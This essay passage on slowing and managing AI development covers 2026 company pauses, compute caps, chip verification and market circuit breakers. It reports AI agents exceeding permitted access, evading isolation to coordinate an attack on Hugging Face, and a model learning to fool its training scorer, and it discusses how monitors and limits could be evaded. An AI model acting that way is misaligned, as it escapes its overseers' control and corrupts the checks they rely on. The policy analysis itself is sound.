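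AI's most favourable feature for restraint is that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. These companies depend on advanced chips, whose supply governments can restrict. This advantage will shrink if training keeps getting cheaper. Restraint also tends to be easier before a technology is widely used, and businesses already rely on AI. A limit on future models would avoid part of that problem because it would leave existing products alone.

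Existing models and specialised systems could replace more powerful general ones for many purposes, such as translation or protein design. But no substitute would give a company or a state the same lead over its rivals. DuPont could sell a different gas to the same customers, whereas an AI company that stopped at today's models might lose its customers to a competitor that kept developing more powerful ones.

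Verification is harder to rate. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much power and equipment, but it is less obvious what they are being used for. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors might be able to tell the two apart if states let them in, but air sampling cannot detect a forbidden training run.

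Military value is the feature of AI that most counts against restraint. A general-purpose system that finds flaws in software, plans operations or speeds up weapons research could help almost any armed force. States gave up CFCs without losing power relative to one another. Even with biological weapons, whose military value was doubtful, the Soviet Union violated the ban on a huge scale.

The cases also differ in how much compliance they require. The Montreal Protocol succeeded with a phase-out of nearly 99 per cent, because the damage depends on the total amount of gas. If 99 of 100 laboratories refrained from making mirror bacteria, the remaining one might still cause a disaster. Korzekwa raises the same problem for AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might threaten everyone. In that case, restraint as strict as that on nuclear power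 would be inadequate. Partial restraint would do more good if the danger comes mostly from large numbers of interacting agents.

### Which cases people remember

Five cases cannot show how much each feature matters, particularly since they aren't a random sample. AI Impacts was looking for resisted temptations and picked promising ones, and Grace was looking for examples to support her argument. Ten successes would be impressive among twenty tempting technologies but not among a thousand, and nobody has counted the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

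The historical record is also biased in the other direction, because historians write about the weapons, scandals and trials that failed restraint produces, while successful restraint often leaves only an unbuilt machine or a research proposal that nobody submitted. For example, He Jiankui is famous, but the scientists who considered a similar experiment and decided against it are mostly unknown.

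Some apparent successes may not be cases of restraint. Grace wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong on her list, since "maybe these just aren't useful". Other apparent successes may be failures that have not yet been discovered. In 1985 an observer could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as ten years of successful restraint, even though the Soviet Union was running an enormous biological weapons programme.

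These biases matter less for premise 4 in its absolute form. A single sound counterexample, however it was found, refutes the claim that people can never hold back a technology with strong incentives behind it or reduce interaction on a large scale. The phase-out of CFCs and the British lockdown are both counterexamples. The biases matter a great deal for the more useful question of how likely people are to restrain AI, because the answer depends on how often comparable attempts succeed. A fairer test would list technologies when scientists first call for restraint, record features such as military value at that point, and follow all of them, including those that later drop out of the news.

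## Slowing AI by company pauses and by agreement between states

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models, but no pause followed. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their work, and by the end of November both wanted limits that would also bind their rivals.

### What the two companies halted

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then decided case by case which work could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success.

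A second reason for the pause, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave this warning on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

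According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so some of the slowdown continued after the pause.

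OpenAI reported tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that Astra was safer. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI designed the tests itself, and later that month another internal model accessed the internet without authorisation, which led to a wider pause. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Astra's successor then did worse on safety tests and that OpenAI dropped the successor's release.

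After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records because of it. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also closed its riskier RL environments (the settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around these environments.

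Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes slowdowns from before the incidents. In February the company threw away three days of training because a model was learning to fool its scoring system. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and put those back only after fixing them.

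| Company | What it halted | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access by an internal model | From September |
| Anthropic | Changes to RL environments | Flaws in the environments | About a month from April |
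| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Unauthorised access during evaluations | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | No incident, by its own account | November to January at least |

A leading company can evidently halt a large training run for weeks and then restart it, but the pauses were short. If METR's measure of task length doubles every 89 days, a complete two-week halt forgoes about 12 per cent growth in task length, and a six-week halt about 39 per cent. The real loss was probably smaller, because both companies continued other research. Investors did not obviously object. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its latest delay, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

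Not all rivals followed OpenAI's September pause. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans. These releases do not show that Google was careless, since its models may not have failed in the same way, but OpenAI had no way of knowing whether they had. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. It also said its pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

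Outsiders knew even less. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed a way for developers to coordinate such decisions. Under their proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and tell the others, who would pause similar work too. They would study the danger, add precautions and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds. In 2026 companies tested, paused and resumed by their own standards. News of one company's failure helped another find a failure of its own, but no agreement required anyone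 to stop because a competitor's model had failed.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old pledge was weaker than many people had thought, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The pledge's removal still supports the race-dynamics version of premise 4, because even a company with a reputation for caution would not bind itself to stop alone.

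Five months later Anthropic paused work even though no pledge required it to. A pause of a few weeks after a visible failure uses up a small part of a company's lead, whereas the pledge could have required it to stop indefinitely while competitors carried on. Amodei presents the current measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how he would realise this.

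### From an open letter to draft laws

The campaign for a coordinated slowdown began in July 2026 with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They left open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down.

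Amodei went further in September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He compares research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models show in detail how AI systems go wrong. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He has access to unreleased models, but he gives no calculation for this forecast.

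Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies allow embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He expects the second step to need government support because parts of it are legally difficult. For example, competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

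Altman promised to match the first step, and Alberto lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who expressed support in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Musk expected research to continue at the same pace while companies held back releases, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers but do nothing about a dangerous model inside a laboratory, where the summer's incidents began. Even the first step has proved difficult, since thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

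Governments were less willing to slow AI. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts. Yet on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence. The channel could help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds.

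On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Compliance is voluntary. Trump had said days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

In October Altman presented three proposals for pacing to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* doubted that all the frontier developers could agree on one. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He warned that AI might speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, so The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges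 industry limits on AI development* predicted a clash over regulation between Trump and the next Congress.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law that would let regulators block a frontier model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk, and would let states pass stricter rules. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed an adjustable limit on superintelligence. Some politicians think these plans are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

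### What a law could limit

Amodei's most specific proposal is a legally required version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from accelerating.

The comparison is apt, because the wait has more effect as AI does more to speed up research. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *W* days, researchers use the old model and get through work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays them by

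W(1 − 1/s) days.

A 90-day wait sets research back by about 8 days if the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would set research back by 7 days if the model doubled the speed. A developer might escape the legal wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable", so regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait.

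A second option is to limit capability. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, though Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. This addresses the danger directly, but developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, after much of the training is over. The tests can also miss problems, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents.

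Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, alongside other tests. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of the company's internal code. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5, which means the average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among that many equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks that new capabilities, which he cannot predict, may appear when the logarithm reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit.

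One advantage of perplexity is that developers can track it during pre-training. But Exame points out that companies test on different data, so their scores are not comparable, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its pre-training score. A common limit would need a shared set of test data that no company had trained on.

The third option, a cap on training compute, is the easiest to check. A developer can calculate the compute before a run starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The drawback is that better methods can get more capability from the same amount of compute.

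### How inspectors would enforce a compute cap

Enforcement would start with the chip supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could require these companies and their customers to report where every advanced chip goes. Owners would then register their data centres, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were there and check what they were being used for.

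A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. People could go on using existing models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 20 times the cap, so a treaty like this would stop frontier development rather than slow it.

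An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty can safely ignore smaller groups. The same run would take about 46 days with 500 chips and less than five days with 5,000. Annual inspections would be too slow to catch such runs, so large sites would need continuous monitoring.

The low cap also weakens the argument that data centres are too big to hide. The largest ones draw as much power as a city, but 500 H100s and their equipment need less than a megawatt, which a single office building could supply. Inspectors would have to rely on a register of where the chips are. If the world had 10 million such chips and the register missed one in a thousand, 10,000 would be unaccounted for. Anyone who gathered them in one place could reach the cap in little more than two days.

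Finding a forbidden run among registered chips looks easier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat parts of it to check that it produced those snapshots. A small random sample of chips is enough if the forbidden run is large. If inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have about a 99 per cent chance of checking at least one chip used in a run on 5,000 chips, but only a 39 per cent chance if the run uses 500.

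Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a model that answers customers can run on small, separate groups of chips. Slow connections between groups would therefore hamper training but still allow ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of that training attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

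### How a fixed cap wears away

Suppose better algorithms multiply what developers can get from a given amount of compute by *a* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap *C* permits as much as

C × aᵗ

would have permitted at the start. Epoch AI has estimated that *a* is about 3 for language models. At that rate, a fixed cap allows 27 times the effective compute after three years. If *a* is 6, it allows 216 times as much.

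| Algorithmic progress | Effective compute under a 10²⁴ cap after three years | Cap needed to hold effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times a year | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Regulators could lower the cap each year, but a lower cap would be harder to enforce. In the faster case, after three years the cap would be below the level at which supervision of training begins under the draft treaty.

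Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. But a cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. So progress under a cap might be slower than threefold a year.

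The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, to keep better algorithms from eroding the cap. Enforcing this would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because a new algorithm can come from a few people with a modest computer. Inspectors would have to judge what researchers are thinking about and prevent them from publishing some of it. A cap without such restrictions is better understood as a delay whose length depends on how fast algorithms improve.

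Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also weaken limits on AI development. A government cannot recall the copies once a developer has published them, and users can train them further, which is why the treaty has a lower limit for existing models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the best open-weight models were nine months behind and kept improving, a cap on American companies alone would keep today's most advanced capabilities from the public for only about nine months. The gap might close more slowly if followers depend on copying the leaders, who would no longer be producing anything new to copy.

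### Objections to slowing

The most common objection is that rivals would gain. A law that covered every American developer would remove this problem within the United States, which is one reason the AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start there, but China would still be a rival. At double research speed, each 90-day wait would shorten the American lead by 45 days, so a six-month lead would last four generations of models if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself.

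Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, to remote data centres and to the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers can use as training data. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States but may make a treaty harder to reach. China has little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind, and the Global Times interpreted Amodei's plan as an attempt to do that. Some of the same controls would still be useful to both sides under a treaty, because a register of chips has to record where they all go.

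The objection applies to a slowdown by one side. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Authoritarian states could not then get ahead, so Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

A second objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If chip stocks double and algorithms improve threefold each year, the largest possible training run becomes 36 times as powerful over a two-year pause. Developers could then make that jump at once, without studying any models in between. Regulators could reduce the danger by raising the cap in small steps and testing models at each one. They could also limit chip production during the pause, and companies would probably buy fewer chips anyway if they could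 not use them to train better models. But if the pause ended suddenly, for instance because a treaty collapsed, regulators would have no time to raise the cap gradually.

Enforcement could also concentrate power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects large companies to write the rules, since only they can afford the lawyers. Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, but one that grew into a competitor would have to meet the same requirements. An international body would need still more power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow action against states that break out of the agreement, possibly including force as a last resort.

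Governments could limit this power by giving inspectors authority only over large training runs, publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to a court. Power is also concentrated without inspectors, because a few companies already make these decisions with little outside control. OpenAI values competition partly as protection against any one company gaining too much power.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, counting only people alive today, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would save a million lives a year, a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points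 would be enough.

The calculation depends on whether the delay would make AI safer, which Barnett, of Mechanize, denies. Some companies are at least putting more effort into safety. OpenAI reports that its recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that it grew much faster after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody has measured how much that work reduced the risk, and a year of it might achieve a great deal or very little.

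## What managing the risk would require

As long as AI development and the interactions around it keep growing, managers must make each interaction less dangerous at least as fast as interactions multiply. Helbing, who supplies much of the case that dense networks are dangerous, also lists remedies in his 2013 paper. Most of them change a network's structure. He complains that the people who design and run strongly coupled systems, such as world finance, have often neglected these remedies.

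### Fuses, friction and backups

Helbing recommends sparser networks and limits on the size of any one system, which also limit the size of a disaster. Operators who can detect trouble quickly enough can disconnect the affected part. Otherwise they should build in weak points that break first, where the damage is small, like a fuse in a circuit or the crush zone of a car. For AI agents, this means keeping them in separate groups. If the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked in 40 sealed groups of 30, each discovery would have reached 29 other agents instead of 1,199. But agents, unlike an electric current, can look for a way around a barrier. OpenAI had meant to isolate every one of these agents, and the agents still found a way to communicate.

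Slower coupling gives people time to respond. Helbing suggests adding friction to processes that move too fast to control, such as a transaction fee that applies only when markets fall. The equivalent for agents is a limit on actions per minute, or a rule that a person must approve some of them. Approval requires many reviewers when agents act quickly. If 1,200 agents each act every ten seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action, checking everything would keep 3,600 reviewers busy at once. Checking one action in a thousand would take about four reviewers, but software would then have to select the dangerous actions for review.

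A central controller may react too slowly. Helbing reports that city traffic flows better when the lights at each junction respond to approaching cars and coordinate with neighbouring lights than when a control centre imposes a plan for a typical day. Similarly, a separate monitor for each group of agents might stop a problem sooner than one office that watches them all.

Helbing also wants backups to work on different principles from the main system, so that one cause cannot disable both. In a varied system, the weakest parts fail first and give early warning. The benefit depends on how different the parts really are. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, both will miss one attack in 10,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared flaw, both will miss about one in 200, so the second monitor only halves the risk.

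Limits on access make the first shock smaller, because an agent that holds the password to one project can damage only that project. Organisations already limit their use of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that software for predicting crime or child maltreatment mostly uses simple, decades-old statistical methods, and gives safety as a major reason. But restricting an AI's actions does not restrict its abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* considers an AI whose only job is to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. That AI would never use a robot or a biology laboratory, but its persuasiveness could itself be dangerous.

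Recovery works best when it starts early. In one of Helbing's simulations, an infection spreads over a grid of 2,500 sites. Each healthy site earns one unit of money per step, and each recovery costs 80. While the money lasts, 40 per cent of infected sites recover at each step. At these rates, once about 76 sites (3 per cent) are infected at the same time, recoveries cost more than the healthy sites earn. When the savings run out, the infection spreads explosively.

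Incident reports can help people act before that point. A California law signed in September 2025 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such reports could warn other developers, but would come too late to stop an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which agents began to organise within hours.

### The Flash Crash and the trading halts

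Stock markets have tried some of these remedies on automated traders. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. Helbing puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion.

The two US market regulators traced the crash to a fund selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when investors were already nervous. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Interactions had multiplied, but few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Others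 dispute how much the fund's order mattered, and a British trader who placed deceptive orders that day later pleaded guilty to fraud.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Many individual shares had no such safeguard and went on falling, some to a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

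Regulators introduced halts for individual shares and tightened the existing ones for the whole market, which had needed a 10 per cent fall. The main rules since 2013 are:

| What stops | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One share | Its price sticks for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the past five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others | 5 minutes |
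| The whole market | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, or later 13%, below the previous close | 15 minutes, except near the end of the day |
| The whole market | The index falls 20% | Rest of the day |

The 7 per cent limit stopped trading across the whole market on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. But on three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without the halts, and exchanges have some interest in finding that their own safeguards work.

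A halt can also speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before it locks them in. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January, prices reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour and the second within minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. The Chinese limits were only 2 percentage points apart. Those in the United States were 6 or 7 points apart, and the working group found no significant magnet effect there in March 2020.

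Pausing one part of a coupled market can disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices should follow those of the shares they hold. The interruptions made it hard for dealers to value the funds, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

### From traders to AI agents

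The best feature of these halts is that nobody has to decide during an emergency whether to stop. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts likewise makes pausing the default. An automatic halt could trigger when unauthorised messages between agents reach a set number. If OpenAI had been monitoring the channel the Hugging Face agents used, a limit of 100 messages would have stopped them within three hours of their first post, before the attack began.

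Stock exchanges have other advantages. Prices are public and most trades go through a limited number of venues, whereas AI agents run at many companies and no single number drops when they start to misbehave. Exchanges can also cancel the worst trades, but nobody can undo the leak of a password. Five minutes may be enough for traders to reconsider what a share is worth, whereas METR's investigators needed days to work out what OpenAI's agents had done. Agents might also learn where a limit lies and stay just below it.

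In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a company could cut off agents while still serving people, and "rollbacks" that undo what an agent has done. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building limits into the chips themselves. A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or stop running a model after a certain amount of computation unless someone renewed its licence. It could also cap the model's speed. An agent working at 50 times human speed does a week of round-the-clock human work in under three and a half hours. At five times human speed, it takes about 34 hours, which gives overseers a better chance of noticing a problem.

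California's law does not go this far. It requires incident reports and published safety plans, but sets no limit on how agents connect.

### Managing by partly stopping

Some measures restrict interaction so directly that they amount to stopping part of the trend. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a hardware test of a cap on how fast AI chips can exchange data. The cap is meant to let owners prove that they are using chips only for permitted work. Suppose that machines training a large model must exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. This takes four seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, but almost 27 minutes over one that carries 0.125. An answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so the slower link barely delays it. Developers could weaken the cap's effect by exchanging data less often. If they did so once every 500 steps, for example,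 the average delay on the slower link would fall to about three seconds per step.

A bandwidth cap would do little to stop agents from coordinating. If the Hugging Face agents had sent 70,000 messages of 2,000 characters each, the total would have been about 140 megabytes, which the slow link could carry in just over a second.

Restrictions on what AI may be used for would go further. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* proposes banning machines from collecting data from people without their consent, learning more than one job, acting where people live unless local humans test and steer them, or having more computing power than their narrow purpose needs. The ban on learning more than one job would by itself end general-purpose AI, though a translation program could survive. The post's stated aim is an indefinite pause.

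In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, host Jim Rutt suggests limiting the growth of technology from outside by capping energy use at about 4,000 watts per person, roughly Portugal's level. His guest Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, agrees that people need to become able to make such choices together.

This is a problem for anyone who favors managing AI on the grounds that nobody can halt the growth of interaction. If people cannot limit interaction at all, they cannot cap bandwidth or keep agents in separate groups, which are some of the main tools of management. If they can impose such limits, premise 4 is false for at least part of the trend.

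### Landry and Ellen on the limits of control

Landry argues that management will fail however well people organise it. To control an AI system, people must know its inputs, have a model of how it works, predict its outputs, judge whether those are safe, and block any that are not. Landry thinks people cannot do any of this well enough for advanced AI over the long term, and if he is right, the only safe choice is not to build it.

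Landry relies partly on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a particular way. He concludes that people cannot generally establish that an AI is even 10 per cent aligned with human interests over the next ten minutes.

That goes beyond the theorem, which covers all possible programs and sets no time limit. Engineers can prove things about particular programs and choose designs that are easy to check. They can also find out what a known program will do with known inputs in its first ten minutes by running it for that long on an isolated computer. Landry has a partial answer, since an AI in the world receives inputs that nobody foresaw, and running a dangerous program is itself a risk. But the theorem does not show that these practical difficulties are insoluble.

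Rutt objects that nobody can guarantee a bridge against every earthquake either, so engineers reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Rutt suggests they could test a language model with a million inputs and study the results. Landry replies that engineers have reliable models of bridges but not of AI. An AI's outputs can also become its later inputs, for example when articles about a chatbot become training data for the next version, so past test results may not hold for future behaviour. Landry's reply is a good argument against relying on tests alone.

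Landry's second argument is about evolution. Once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, he argues, the parts whose effects help them persist will spread, whatever goals their designers gave them. By then, people will have lost their economic importance, and with it their leverage. Making computer chips takes temperatures that would kill any living thing, and computers run best in cold, dry conditions, so he concludes that over centuries the machines will make the Earth unfit for life.

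Landry also points out that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the sun's in less than 400 years. By a rough calculation, this would take sustained growth of more than 5 per cent a year. Rutt replies that a trend that cannot go on for ever will stop, as the S-curves of population and trade suggest.

Remmelt Ellen, who has tried to make Landry's reasoning easier to follow, defends it in the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*. A critic there points out that Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for centuries, although eating them might be beneficial. The critic concludes that an intelligent species can resist such pressures, and that designers might make AI even better at resisting them. Ellen answers that self-sufficient machines would not depend on people, and that a few exceptions in a large population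 of machines could cause disaster.

The critic concludes that the argument shows at most that the problem cannot be solved in practice. Ellen replies that this would be reason enough to restrict AI. That is fair, but a practical claim needs evidence that error correction cannot keep up with selection, and neither side has measured these. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research field meant to verify the premises and the reasoning, so the impossibility claim is still a hypothesis. The claim also concerns machines that can sustain themselves, so it gives little reason to think that people cannot manage today's agents.

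### Whether safety work makes the fall worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, present a different argument against management. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her to climb higher, so she will fall further. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
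2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The first premise is the easiest to attack. Suppose that without safety work a failure is certain and does 10 units of harm, while with safety work a failure would do 100 units. The work is still worthwhile if it brings the chance of ever having a failure below 10 per cent.

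Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough, because it depends on fallible people and equipment. The last small risks are also the hardest to remove, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI improved attack and defence equally, a short lapse in defence could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failure, but they do not make it certain, because the total risk can stay low for ever if the hazard falls quickly enough.

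A second reply is that people learn from failures. The Hugging Face attack was far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths, but it led two companies to pause some of their work. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures would make each later failure worse too. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a severe failure would end AI development for good but a mild one would not.

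Some safety measures both prevent failures and limit the damage when failures happen. Keeping groups of agents separate and testing backups can do this, whereas training that makes a chatbot reliable enough to sell also brings in money for more powerful models. Even separation and backups could encourage a company to build something more dangerous, so managers would have to ask what each measure makes possible as well as what it prevents.

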